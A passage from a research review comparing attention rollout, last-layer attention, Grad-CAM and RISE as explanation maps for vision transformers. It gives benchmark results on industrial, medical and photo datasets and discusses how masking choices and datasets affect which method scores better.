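| Rollout, last-layer attention, RISE | ViT-Tiny, pretrained | MVTec | Deletion with zeros (lower is better) | 0.77, 0.86, 0.66 |
| Rollout, Grad-CAM | U-Net with transformer layers | Foot ulcers | Share of the map inside the wound (higher is better) | 0.10, 0.87 |
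| Rollout, Grad-CAM | U-Net with transformer layers | Foot ulcers | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | −0.07, −0.12 |
| Rollout, raw attention | MedGemma-4B | Chest X-rays | Correlation with covering patches (higher is better) | −0.26, −0.26 |

Masking is the single cause with the clearest evidence, which comes from the wafer experiment with blurring. The models, wafer maps and heat maps stayed the same, and changing only how the masked areas were filled reordered the results.

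Rollout most likely falls so far behind on the VOC and COCO photographs because they contain a second class. The other three methods, which unlike rollout take the class into account, scored higher on these images than on ImageNet, so the images weren't simply harder to explain.

The benchmark used the same photographs and scoring for all eight networks, so Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT must come from the network or from how Grad-CAM computes its maps from it. This evidence covers only how well the maps locate objects, because the benchmark's faithfulness scores were too noisy to compare networks.

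No study isolates the effect of the images. Jia and colleagues' experiments on wafer maps and MVTec differed in the images, their resolution, the number of labels and the model's earlier training. Any of these differences could explain why rollout was clearly useful on wafer maps but doubtful on MVTec.

Neither rollout nor last-layer attention is better in general. Rollout was better on both industrial datasets and in Chefer, Gur and Wolf's original ImageNet test. Last-layer attention was better in the LibraGrad tests on ImageNet and in the deletion test by Covert and colleagues on ten ImageNet classes. Those studies removed parts of the image in different ways. Anyone choosing between the two maps should therefore test both on the model they are using, with masking that suits its images.
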